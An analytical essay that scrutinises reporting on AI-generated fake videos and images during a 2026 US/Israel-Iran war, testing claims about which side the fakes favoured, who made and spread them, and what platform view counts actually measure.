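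These arguments make a pro-Iranian majority likely, especially among fakes of combat, but they don't show how large it is or replace a sample that includes both sides. A researcher could build such a sample by using neutral search terms in several languages to find AI videos of the war, then asking two people to label each video separately without seeing who posted it. The Community Notes about AI that Brookings counted on X would be a convenient starting point, although Brookings did not sort them by side.

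### How the 110 became pro-Iranian

Other writers soon attached Cyabra's finding to the Times's number. The Decoder kept the word "majority" when it applied the finding to the Times's fakes. Six days after the Times article, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a foreign policy institute in Washington, left the word out of its brief *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), writing that the Times had identified "more than 110 unique deepfakes that convey a pro-Iran message". The brief doesn't mention Cyabra.

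FDD also writes that Iranian government-linked networks produced the majority of the AI-generated material about the war, but it gives no source. If FDD took "majority" from Cyabra's finding, it turned a claim about what the videos conveyed into one about who made them.

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, refers to "over 110 unique deepfakes promoting pro-Iran narratives", nearly the same wording as FDD's. It cites FDD on how Russia and China amplify Iranian content, so it may have taken this wording from FDD too. It also wrongly says that the Times count and Cyabra's total for views come from "the same window". Cyabra's total comes from the report on the war's first eight days, while the Times covered about two weeks.

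The change from "most" to "all" is large. Even if Cyabra had sorted the Times's list, "most" would require only 56 of the 110 items to be pro-Iranian, and the other 54 could favour Israel, the United States or nobody. A reader of FDD or The Cipher Brief would reasonably conclude that the Times had found only pro-Iranian fakes, or that its reporters had looked only for Iranian propaganda.

Merging the findings also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The newspaper was citing the analytics firm, but the two appear to have discovered the same pro-Iranian lean independently. Brookings adds to this impression by mentioning "one recent report" that traced a deepfake campaign to the Iranian regime through identical captions and synchronised posting, details that closely match Cyabra's report. Much of the support for the pro-Iranian lean comes from a single company's study of one side, although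 a reader of all these articles could count five sources for it.

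## Who made and spread them

Attribution means finding out who made or directed a piece of content, which is a separate question from whom the content favours. The people who spread an AI fake often don't know the person who made it. If an Iranian official had reposted the "Vids Booster" video of Tel Aviv without its AI label, for example, the Iranian state would have spread a fake it hadn't made.

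Open publication is the best evidence that a state spread a fake. When a state newspaper posts an AI image under its own name, the publisher is known, though the newspaper may have copied the image from elsewhere. Evidence that a state secretly controls an account is the next strongest, and usually consists of technical data such as where the user connects from. Coordinated behaviour is weaker evidence. Forty accounts that post the same video with the same caption in the same minute probably have one operator, but that operator could work for a ministry or for himself. Agreement with a government's message is the weakest evidence, because the government's supporters and people seeking views may post the same thing.

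### Fakes on official accounts

Iranian state channels published AI fakes under their own names. The Tehran Times posted an altered satellite picture, and Iran's embassy in Austria posted an image of a bloodied backpack. State media had already shared an AI-generated image of a downed F-35 fighter jet in June 2025, according to a PolitiFact overview of Iran's influence operations (Tuquero, 2026).

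These cases prove that the state took part, but they are few, and some of the AI material on official accounts doesn't pretend to be footage. *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war*, a late-March Times article by Myers, Hsu and Thompson, describes a video by the Iranian state network SSN TV that mocks Trump's failure to win military help from allies. It shows Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un laughing as they listen to a rap song. In May, the EU's police agency, Europol, announced that an operation across 19 countries had shut down thousands of accounts affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards. *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that AI-generated videos in these posts glorified the Guards, which a video can do without passing for real footage.

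Emerson Brooking, who studies influence operations at the Atlantic Council, told Tuquero that Iran covertly places biased material but that it is "rarely wholly invented". If so, an invented battle would depart from Iran's usual method of using fake people to spread its own account of real events.

### The Clemson network

Two days before the Times published its count, researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina exposed a network of fake social media accounts. *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) attributes at least 62 accounts to the Revolutionary Guards. One group posted in Spanish and claimed to be in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile, while the other posed as people from the British Isles. The Jerusalem Post counts 61 accounts, with 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky. A figure of 34 also circulated, which matches the number of X accounts posing as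 British or Irish.

There is good evidence that someone in Iran controlled these accounts. X's data showed five of them connecting through the "Iran Android App" and ten through the "West Asia Android App". Their operators apparently used virtual private networks, which make a connection seem to come from another country but don't change which version of the app is on the phone. Instagram's data placed eight of the nine accounts there in Iran. One supposedly British account copied a post from another account and left a Persian character at the start of a hashtag, perhaps because the person typing had just switched keyboards.

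A location in Iran was also more informative than usual in March 2026, because the government had cut off internet access for almost everyone there. On 10 March a government spokesperson said that it would provide access to "those who can carry our voice further". Someone who could post from Iran throughout the war probably had such permission or a way around the shutdown.

The link to the Guards in particular depends partly on evidence from earlier operations. *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani* (O’Connor, 2026) examined four accounts that posed as young people from Northern Ireland and whose operators used ChatGPT to create some of their material. OpenAI and the Clemson Media Forensics Hub both attribute those accounts to Storm-2035, an operation they tie to the Guards. OpenAI can see how its own customers use ChatGPT, so its agreement adds to Clemson's evidence. In an earlier study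 of accounts pushing Scottish independence, Clemson said a network was run "by or on behalf of" the Guards, which could include contractors.

Within a day of the first strikes, the 2026 accounts switched from posting about Scottish independence and American immigration raids to posting about the war. Ella Murray told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the accounts posted the same footage and hashtags. The switch is much better evidence of state direction than pro-Iranian content alone, because real Scottish nationalists would not all have changed the subject on the same day.

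But we can learn little from the network about who made the AI fakes. Its X accounts had published 59,403 original posts, and The Jerusalem Post mentions one AI image among them, of a supposedly destroyed American base. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien mention more than one such image but don't say how many. The operators copied some posts word for word from real influencers with millions of followers, so they may have copied the pictures too. Clemson also judged that the accounts had relatively limited reach.

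Meta announced in March that it had removed another Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook pages. The company said it had not yet seen new campaigns linked to the war, but that such operations take time to set up.

### Pictures sold through news agencies

The Iranian agency SalamPix supplied the AI-generated pictures that Der Spiegel removed from its Iran coverage. They went to Abaca in France, which passed them on to the German picture databases dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. According to Kaptur, a site about the photography business, agencies generally vet a supplier once and then trust what it sends. The Dutch agency ANP handles about 60,000 images a day and can't check them all by hand. German courts protect publishers who rely on a recognised agency, until the publishers have a concrete reason for doubt.

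After a tip from the Belgian agency Belga, ANP checked the SalamPix material and blocked around 1,000 pictures as a precaution against the supplier, so that figure is not a count of fakes. The forensics company Neuramancer tested five suspicious images for Der Spiegel. According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, Neuramancer classed three as likely AI-generated: an Iranian aircraft carrier seen from above, Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. The fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, had traces of the AI tool Flux 2. The fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls, showed no sign of AI.

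An Iranian photographer admitted that he had put images from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards into the agency's system without labelling them. His admission, as The Decoder and Kaptur relay it, doesn't establish that the AI-made pictures came from that platform. The Guards' material still reached a Western supply chain. This had also happened without AI in 2008, when the Guards released a photo of a missile test with an extra missile added to hide a misfire, and it reached front pages through AFP.

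Some of the SalamPix fakes are also odd as propaganda. DW, which had used the agency's pictures itself, found an AI-generated image from January that shows Iranian security forces firing at protesters. Another, supposedly from 2022, shows protesters clashing with security forces. The Guards had no obvious reason to fake either scene, or an embassy in Niger. A supplier who wanted more pictures to sell might well have produced this mixture, so the motive looks at least partly commercial.

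### Testing the bursts

Cyabra's case for state direction is the broadest, covering thousands of posts rather than a few dozen accounts. Cyabra lists four signs that the pro-Iranian material came from a structured campaign: thousands of posts repeated the same narratives, many accounts reused the same videos and captions, the same hashtags kept appearing together, and large numbers of posts arrived in bursts. Myers and colleagues presented this to Times readers as evidence of a campaign "by Iran".

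Repeated narratives and hashtags are weak evidence of coordination. People choose a hashtag like #standwithiran so that strangers who agree with them can find the post. People also tend to reuse clips that go viral. Nearly identical captions are more suspicious, especially if they contain the same mistakes, although people who want views also copy the captions of successful videos.

The bursts can be tested against Cyabra's own total. It reports 1,053 posts on 5 March at 07:00 UTC and 1,191 more at 11:00. Its 37,000 content units over eight days come to an average of

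37,000 / (8 × 24) ≈ 193 per hour

so the two peaks were about 5.5 and 6.2 times the average. If each peak covers two hours, which Cyabra's description of "1–2 hour windows" allows, they were only about three times the average.

A peak of that size doesn't require a central command. At 07:00 UTC it was 10:30 in Tehran, noon in Pakistan and 12:30 in India, and at 11:00 UTC it was still afternoon in all three. If people posted twice as much on 5 March as on an average day of the war, and three times as much in the busiest hours as in an average hour of that day, the average of 193 posts an hour would rise to 193 × 2 × 3 = 1,158, between the two reported peaks. Dramatic news could easily have this effect. Cyabra also picked these examples from 192 hours, and the busiest hours of any war will be far above the average.

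Post counts for the hours between the peaks would help settle this. If time zones were responsible, 08:00, 09:00 and 10:00 should have been busy too. Scheduled posts or two separate news events would be more likely if posting almost stopped between two sharp spikes. Cyabra could also have compared the peaks with ordinary posts about the war, or checked whether the same accounts kept posting within seconds of each other. Clemson made a similar comparison of posting times and found that they were nearly identical among the Spanish-language accounts it studied.

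Even proof of coordination wouldn't show that Iran was responsible. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes a network that timed its posts around Israel's strike on Evin Prison and called for the overthrow of Iran's government. Cyabra's main evidence that the 2026 campaign came from Iran is its similarity to campaigns Cyabra detected after Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. The 2026 campaign and the earlier ones all portrayed Iran as dominant and used the hashtag #israelterroriststate. But any supporter of Iran might do the same, and the comparison helps only if the earlier campaigns were correctly attributed to Iran.

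Cyabra has a better clue, a TikTok account that had posted nothing for months and then published 44 fakes after the war began. The account's stated location was Los Angeles, but Cyabra places it in Iran. Cyabra doesn't explain how it determined this, but if it is right, the location is evidence about who controlled the account.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied suspicious accounts more carefully. Its *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars* analyses 9,012 posts from the feeds of 19 Bluesky accounts. CSIS researchers chose accounts whose behaviour and themes resembled those in earlier reports on Iranian operations, and they warn readers not to treat the results as proof of state backing. Because the accounts were chosen partly for repeating Iran's themes, finding those themes in their posts is to be expected.

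### How many fake accounts there were

Cyabra attributes the campaign to "tens of thousands" of inauthentic accounts, meaning accounts it judges to be fake from their behaviour and profiles. It also gives a figure of 19% for involvement in spreading the material, which most likely means that 19% of the accounts taking part were fake. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the 37,000 units had at most 37,000 authors, and 19% of that is about 7,000. The number of fake authors must be lower still, since some accounts posted many times. If each author posted three times on average, about 2,300 would be fake.

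Both figures could be right if Cyabra included accounts that only shared or commented. For 20,000 fake accounts to make up 19%, about 105,000 accounts would have had to take part. That is possible for material this popular, but "deployed" would then be a strong word for accounts that may only have shared a post.

On either reading, Cyabra judged only about a fifth of the accounts to be fake, and it attributes only 18 million of the campaign's 145 million views (about 12%) to them. The other accounts could still have ties to Tehran, since the Tehran Times posts from an authentic account. Fake accounts also don't have to belong to a state. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* reports that X found one man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI videos of the war, half as many accounts as in the Clemson network. They might well have passed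 for a government campaign if X had not traced them to him.

### Money from views

X pays some of its users for posts that attract attention. To join its revenue-sharing programme, a user needs a paid X Premium subscription and five million organic impressions within three months, according to Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at the Queensland University of Technology. X doesn't publish its rates, but Graham told BBC Verify that it might pay about $8 to $12 per million "verified user impressions", or views by other paying subscribers.

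At that estimate, even a very successful fake earns little. Ten million views by subscribers would bring in 80 to 120 dollars, and most viewers don't subscribe. Graham calls viral AI content "a money printer", which seems exaggerated for one video but makes more sense for many. Someone running 31 accounts, each with ten million views by subscribers a month, would earn roughly 2,500 to 3,700 dollars a month. That is a good income in much of the world, and the videos take minutes to make.

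X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that "99%" of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to game these payments. X has not released data to support the figure, and it covers only X, whereas Cyabra found that most of the campaign's views came from TikTok. Bier was also explaining why people spread the videos, not who made them. But X can see who its users are and whom it pays, so his claim about their motive deserves some weight, though the exact figure does not.

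Other people posted fakes with no prospect of payment. Alimardani told Tuquero that it is hard to know why people use AI to spread the regime's narratives, because they could be genuine sympathisers or contractors. Many users probably just believed what they saw. The American businessman Grant Cardone shared an AI video of the Burj Khalifa on fire and ignored Bier's request to label it, but nothing about that suggests a connection with Iran.

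State and commercial motives can also overlap. In February, before the war, the Tech Transparency Project reported that Iranian officials and state-controlled media had X Premium accounts, which can share in advertising revenue. X then removed the blue ticks from some of them. An official account with Premium could in principle have earned money from posts that served the government, though nobody appears to have shown that X paid any such account.

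### X's rule of 3 March

On 3 March, Bier announced that X would suspend users from revenue sharing for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI had made them. A second offence would get them permanently removed from the programme. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* calls this the platform's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI content. 404 Media points out that the rule doesn't prevent users from posting the videos.

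X said it would identify violations from Community Notes and from data that some AI tools embed in their files. Both methods miss a lot. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, their newsletter on digital deception, looked at notes from the days just before the rule. Mantzarlis found 11 posts, with 36 million views, that had a published note about AI-made material on the war. Another 38 posts, with 47 million views, had only a proposed note, which X shows to the public only if users who usually disagree rate it as helpful. If X had relied on published notes alone, it would have caught 22% of these posts, which had 43% of the views.

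All the accounts with notes in that sample had blue ticks, so they had at least the subscription needed to earn money. This fits a profit motive but doesn't prove it, because X also shows subscribers' posts to more people, which makes them more likely to become popular and attract a note, whatever the reason for posting them.

About a week after the announcement, Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told AFP that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI content about the war. X didn't answer when AFP asked how many accounts it had suspended from payments, according to Channels Television's *AI Fakes About Iran-US War Swirl On X Despite Policy Crackdown*. Researchers told AFP that a vast number of the users posting AI content weren't in the programme, so X had no payments to take away.

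If most people who posted fakes on X did so for its payments, strict enforcement of the rule should have reduced the number of fakes there compared with TikTok, which had announced no similar rule. Bodnar's impression that little had changed could mean that money mattered less than Bier claimed, or that X hardly enforced the rule. Outsiders can't tell which without X's enforcement figures.

### Whether Iranian networks made most of the videos

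FDD's claim that Iranian government-linked networks produced the majority of the AI videos goes well beyond the evidence. Researchers have publicly tied only a handful of the fakes to Iranian state channels or covert accounts, and even these ties mostly concern who posted the fakes rather than who made them. The true number may be higher because covert operators hide their work, but the known cases are too few to support "majority".

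Other specialists describe a more mixed group of makers. Max Lesser, a senior analyst at FDD itself, told Tuquero that he had seen accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war. Some appeared to be commercially driven. Tuquero concludes that the misinformation "cannot solely be attributed" to Iran's influence operations.

A pattern described by the analytics company Graphika may explain how the Iranian state could be important without making most of the fakes. Iranian state television airs a misleading story, online influencers create AI-generated media about it, and bot networks linked to China and Russia help spread the result. The images of the burning USS Abraham Lincoln fit the beginning of this pattern, since the Revolutionary Guards had announced an attack on the ship. In such a case, Iran is responsible for the false claim even though whoever made the images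 may have had no contact with any official.

FDD similarly writes that Iran, Russia and China cooperate without close coordination or central command. That is plausible, but it makes similar posts weaker evidence that someone directed them all. If governments can push the same story without coordinating, so can sympathisers and people chasing views. Most of the makers probably had no tie to the Iranian state, because the tools were cheap and open to anyone. Nobody appears to have checked, which would require taking a fair sample of the fakes, tracing each to its earliest post and establishing who controlled that account.

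### Trump's accusation

On 15 March, President Trump went further than FDD and accused Western media of working with Iran. In a post that day, reproduced by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, he wrote that outlets behind the story of the burning carrier should face treason charges.

In a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters checked three examples that Trump gave that day. One was his claim that Iran's explosive "kamikaze boats" did not exist. Reuters had verified images, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, of such boats apparently attacking two tankers and killing at least one crew member. Another was his claim that pictures of 250,000 people at a rally for Mojtaba Khamenei were "totally AI generated" and that the event never took place. Reuters found no Western report with that figure, but it and many other organisations had published real photographs of the crowds in Tehran.

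Trump's claim about the USS Abraham Lincoln had more basis than his other two examples, because AI-generated images of the ship in flames did exist. But Western outlets had not widely repeated Iran's claim of a strike, so the example did not support his charge that the press had worked with Iran.

Four days later, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Iran made such images "to lie to their own people". Most Iranians could not get online to see them, and Myers and colleagues think the images were meant for people abroad. The administration had closed some of the offices that might have investigated, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center and an FBI task force on foreign influence.

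The day before Trump's post, Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had warned broadcasters that were "running hoaxes and news distortions" to change course before their licences came up for renewal (Fortune, 2026). The press freedom group CPJ (2026) explains that the commission licenses individual stations, not national networks, and doesn't regulate cable or streaming news. Revoking a licence over editorial content would be unprecedented. The threat also had little bearing on The Wall Street Journal, the outlet Trump named in his post, because a newspaper doesn't need a broadcasting licence.

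## What "seen millions of times" measures

Thompson and Cardia wrote that people had seen the 110 fakes "millions of times" on networks like X, TikTok and Facebook. This is a count of views, not of the people who saw the fakes or believed them. Someone who plays a video of a burning aircraft carrier five times can add five views, even if they know AI made it.

### How X, TikTok and Facebook count

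X counts a view each time a post appears on the screen of a logged-in user. According to X's *About view counts*, this applies whether the user follows the author or finds the post by searching. Authors add to the count when they look at their own posts, and someone who sees a post on the web and then on a phone is counted twice. Views of a post embedded in a news article don't count.

Videos on X also have a separate counter. According to X's developer documentation, a video that appears in several posts has one combined view count. If ten posts share a video with two million views, a researcher who copies the video count from each post and adds the counts together will get 20 million.

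Since November 2024, Facebook has counted a view each time a video plays or a photo or text post is on screen, including repeats by the same person, as Meta's *Introducing Views to simplify content distribution metrics* (2024) explains. Under the older measure for photos, three looks by one person on the same day counted once, and now they count as three views.

Meta has a more exact rule for its *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a quarterly list of the most popular posts in the United States. According to the report's guide, a post must cover at least half the screen for a quarter of a second to count as viewed. For this list, Meta also estimates the number of "viewers", or separate accounts, so someone who sees a post every morning for a week counts as seven views but one viewer. On ordinary posts, outsiders normally see only the number of views.

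TikTok's rule is less clear. Winnin, an analytics company, says in *What is the view and engagement coverage for each platform?* that TikTok has no detailed official documentation on how it counts views. Agorapulse, which sells software for managing social media accounts, says a view is counted when a video starts to play and that one user can generate several. If Graphed's *What Does Post Views Mean on TikTok Analytics?* is right, every loop counts as another view. TikTok repeats a video until the user swipes on, so a person who puts the phone down for a minute could add seven or eight views to an eight-second clip.

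Adding the three platforms' view counts together therefore mixes appearances on a screen with plays of a video. Suppose a woman scrolls past the fake of the burning Burj Khalifa on X, sees the same post again on her laptop, lets the clip play three times on TikTok and plays it once on Facebook. The total would include six views from her, though she may have paid attention only once. The sum has no exact unit, but it is still a rough guide to how widely a fake spread.

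Platforms can count video views more strictly for advertisements. According to Emplifi's *Video views (ADS)*, an ad view requires at least three seconds on Facebook and Instagram, and at least two seconds with at least half the video in view on X. The totals for war fakes would be lower under these rules, but only the platforms could calculate by how much.

### Totals from 21.9 million to a billion

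Several other groups published totals for false or AI-made content about the war. AFP reported one from NewsGuard, Dale reported one for CNN, and BBC Verify and Cyabra published their own. The largest is in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation.

| Who gave the total | Views | What it covers | Where | Period |
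|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, citing NewsGuard | over 21.9 million | "fabricated visuals" that made Iran look more menacing | X | to 4 March |
| BBC Verify | hundreds of millions | AI-made videos and satellite images with false claims | online, platforms not listed | about the first week |
| Cyabra | over 145 million | 37,000 content units promoting Iran's narrative | TikTok, Facebook, X, Instagram | 28 February to 7 March |
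| Dale | tens of millions | fakes that experts had identified as AI-made | social media | to 11 March |
| Thompson and Cardia | millions | 110 AI fakes | X, TikTok, Facebook and others | about two weeks to 13 March |
| ISD | over 1 billion | all posts by two networks of about 20 accounts each | X | 28 February to 27 March |

BBC Verify reported hundreds of millions of views before Dale reported tens of millions and the Times reported millions. The later figures are smaller even though views only accumulate, but the three newsrooms counted different items, and "millions" sets only a minimum. According to BBC Verify, the Burj Khalifa video alone had tens of millions of views. The Times very likely found that fake because it was so famous, and it would have been enough to justify "millions". The 49 X posts that Mantzarlis collected had 83 million views. The Times's wording is therefore true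 but probably a large understatement. The reporters may have added up only the posts they found themselves, or chosen a word that nobody could dispute.

Another widely available figure, 100 million views, almost certainly comes from BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*, which is about the June 2025 war and gives over 100 million as the combined views of the three most viewed fake videos. DigiconAsia's *AI disinformation campaigns surge in US/Israel-Iran war* (2026) credits BBC Verify with the figure but applies it to the most popular AI fakes of the 2026 war. Even for the 2025 war, it may not be a total for AI fakes, because BBC Verify doesn't say that AI made all three videos, and the same article describes a flight simulator clip that had 21.1 million views on TikTok.

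NewsGuard's figure of 21.9 million views probably includes views of miscaptioned footage. AFP gives the figure just after describing video-game clips passed off as missile strikes and AI images of sinking American warships, such as the USS Abraham Lincoln. In NewsGuard's own list of false claims, Marchl and colleagues debunk the June 2025 video of a supposed strike on that ship and a photo that had been online since June 2013. If so, an unknown share of the 21.9 million views were of AI fakes. The list, which also covers false claims of every kind, had grown by 13 November to 169 claims with "hundreds of millions of views".

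Old footage can attract more views than a fabricated picture. In *Iran’s state media ramps up disinformation campaign as the US-Iran conflict wages*, Lahiri relays two examples from a Wired investigation. A post that supposedly showed missiles over Dubai had more than 4 million views, but the footage was of an attack on Tel Aviv in October 2024. A fabricated before-and-after image of Khamenei's compound had about 375,000 views.

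ISD's total of a billion views covers everything the two networks posted, true or false. One network had more than 772 million views and the other more than 370 million. The larger network's most viewed post, seen more than 16 million times, listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. An AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv had over 11 million views, but the post carried an AI label, so it doesn't meet the definition of an AI fake. Other AI clips from the same network had no label and drew millions of views.

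Some groups don't count views. Full Fact (2026) identified 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images that had "thousands of interactions between them". Interactions, such as comments and shares, are much rarer than views. Cyabra's material had 9.4 million interactions and 145 million views, or about one interaction for every 15 views. Full Fact's total therefore looks tiny next to the others partly because it counts interactions.

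### Cyabra's 145 million

Cyabra's view counts cover all the pro-Iranian content it collected, not only AI fakes. It reports over 105 million views on TikTok, about 72% of its total of 145 million. Its shares for the other platforms come to about 26 million views on Facebook (18%), 14 million on X (9.8%) and 300,000 on Instagram (0.2%), so the figures are consistent with one another.

Fourteen million is far too low to be the total for X. NewsGuard had found 21.9 million views there by 4 March, and the posts Mantzarlis collected had 83 million. Neither collected quite the same kind of material as Cyabra, but a difference this large suggests that Cyabra missed many popular posts on X. If so, TikTok's real share of the views was well below 72%.

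The fake accounts' share of about 12% is less certain, because Cyabra's report describes their 18 million views as "potential". Analytics companies often use that word for an estimate of how many people could have seen a post, based on follower numbers, rather than for views a platform has recorded. If Cyabra means this, the 12% compares an estimate with a count and is weak evidence of who drew the views.

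Two TikTok accounts in the report make the 18 million harder to understand. One, which Cyabra places in Iran, had 3.3 million views. The other, iranwar49, had over 12 million on posts about weapons of mass destruction, according to Cyabra's later overview. If Cyabra classed both as fake, as the overview implies, they account for more than 15 million of the 18 million. The "tens of thousands" of other fake accounts would have had less than 3 million views together, or about 135 each if there were 20,000. Nearly all the fake accounts would then have had almost no audience, though the 18 million may not consist of recorded views.

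The overview also attributes all 37,000 posts to the fake accounts but gives those accounts only 18 million potential views. If the fake accounts had published every post, the other 127 million potential views would be theirs too.

Benson and Novoselsky (2026) later wrote in *Iran War and AI Fuel Fake Images* that tens of thousands of mostly pro-Iranian TikTok accounts had shared content that reached 145 million views in the first two weeks. Cyabra's report covered only eight days, placed about 40 million of those views on other platforms, and didn't attribute the whole total to those accounts. The longer period may come from the phrase "under two weeks" in Cyabra's overview, which is true of eight days but easy to misread.

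In Cyabra's second study, 47 inauthentic accounts posted AI videos of American military funerals and other scenes of loss, and had over 40 million views, 1.1 million likes and nearly 93,000 shares. That is more than twice the views that the first study gives for tens of thousands of accounts, which is another reason to doubt that the 18 million measures the same thing. The overview calls the 40 million "additional", but it gives only an end date for the second study, 23 March. The two collections may overlap, so adding the 40 million to reach 185 million could count some views twice.

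### How a few hits dominate

The average content unit in Cyabra's first study had about 3,900 views (145 million / 37,000), but probably hardly any were close to that average. The most popular video shown in the report had 7 million views, another had 5 million and a third had 2.9 million. These three videos were fewer than one in 10,000 of the units but had 14.9 million views, about 10% of the total. Another fake in the report had just over 70 views.

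Views were also concentrated in a few posts and accounts. The account with 3.3 million views had published 44 fakes. One drew 2.9 million views, and the other 43 averaged about 9,000 each. In the second study, an account that had switched from humorous AI videos of children to the war received 17 million of the 40 million views. Individual funeral videos reached 6.5 million views. In the smaller of ISD's networks, an account called Times of Iran News received about 40% of the views.

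Because reporters tend to find the most-viewed fakes first, the Times's 110 items may include a small share of the fakes but a large share of the views. Even if the Times overlooked a thousand videos with 1,000 views each, it missed only a million views, far fewer than the Burj Khalifa video alone received.

The disadvantage of counting views is that one mistake about a popular item can change the total a great deal. Including ISD's labelled Tel Aviv video among the fakes, for example, adds 11 million views. Counting a sharpened photograph adds only one item, but it can add many views if the photograph was popular.

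### What the counters miss

The largest gap in the view count is probably private messages, where the Times could only call the views "countless". A video that a cousin sends on WhatsApp may also be more persuasive than the same video on X, since people tend to trust a relative more than an unknown account.

Deleted posts cause a different problem, because their view counters usually disappear with them. X removed accounts from both of the networks ISD was studying, and ISD couldn't collect full data on some of those accounts. A newspaper that adds up counters two weeks into a war will miss posts that platforms removed in the first few days, unless somebody recorded the numbers. If the platforms removed the worst fakes first, the missing posts could include some of the most popular.

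Reposts can make a total too low or too high. A reporter who counts the views on only one of the 300 or more posts with the Tel Aviv missile video will miss the views on the rest, but adding up X's video counter from every post could count the same views many times. People also see the clip in screenshots and on television, where no platform counter records their views.

Some recorded views may come from bots or from people who did not choose to watch. ISD thinks the networks probably used coordinated fake activity to inflate their popularity. Cyabra describes accounts that flooded certain videos with comments so that TikTok's algorithm would show those videos to more users. The resulting views can come from real people, but they reflect the operators' effort as well as the public's interest.

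View counts also include views by people who already knew that a clip was fake. A fact-checker who replays a video ten times can add ten views. Blue Square Alliance, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, found more than 800,000 posts on X about the rumour that Netanyahu was dead, including posts that questioned or debunked it. Together they had over 430 million impressions, which is X's term for the number of times a post appears on a screen. Many of those impressions could have been of posts saying he was alive.

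### From views to people, and from people to belief

The Decoder's "millions of viewers" is probably right, although the Times didn't report it. If the fakes had 100 million views and each viewer accounted for 20 of them, they would have reached 5 million people. BBC Verify's total of hundreds of millions of views makes an audience of that size likely. None of these totals supports the much stronger claim that hundreds of millions of people saw the fakes.

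Belief is harder to establish, because none of these totals came from asking viewers what they thought. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that the fakes were "landing hard" and that "People believe it and they're amplifying it." Moustafa Ayad of ISD told AFP that the speed and scale of false visuals were driving much of the confusion about targets and casualties. Both study this material professionally, so their judgement carries some weight, but neither quoted a survey or an experiment, and people who share a fake don't always believe it.

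Some people clearly believed the fakes, since The Times of India reported one of the Tel Aviv videos as real. But such cases don't show what share of viewers believed a typical fake.

ISD itself describes the two networks' output as propaganda meant "to amuse and entertain" audiences, not to convince or deceive them, which fits poorly with Farid's conclusion. That description may be too sweeping, since the same networks posted unlabelled footage of captured American soldiers and false reports of Netanyahu's death. But it is a good reason not to treat each of the billion views as an attempt at deception, let alone a successful one.

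A view count is a poor guide to how many people believed a fake. Suppose a fake has 10 million views and each person sees it twice on average, so it reaches 5 million people. If 40% of them pay attention and a quarter of those believe it, 500,000 people are deceived. With four views per person, 20% paying attention and a tenth of those believing it, the number falls to 50,000. With 1.25 views per person, 80% paying attention and half of those believing it, the number rises to 3.2 million. The percentages are invented, but none is absurd, and the largest result is 64 times the smallest.

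Researchers could narrow this range by showing a random sample of people a mix of real and fake clips from the war and asking which they think are real. To learn how many people had already seen the fakes, they would also need to ask which clips each person remembered. Some people claim to remember things they have never seen, so the survey should include a few new fakes that nobody has posted. The share of people who say they remember those would suggest how far to discount the other answers.

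The survey questions would have to separate believing that a picture is real from believing that the event happened. Iranian missiles did hit Israel, so a viewer can recognise a video of Tel Aviv as AI-made and still correctly believe that there was an attack. Another viewer may think the video is real and greatly overestimate the damage. A fake can also do harm without convincing anyone. Alimardani told BBC Verify that such videos damage people's trust in verified information, so the survey would also need to measure how many people reject real clips.
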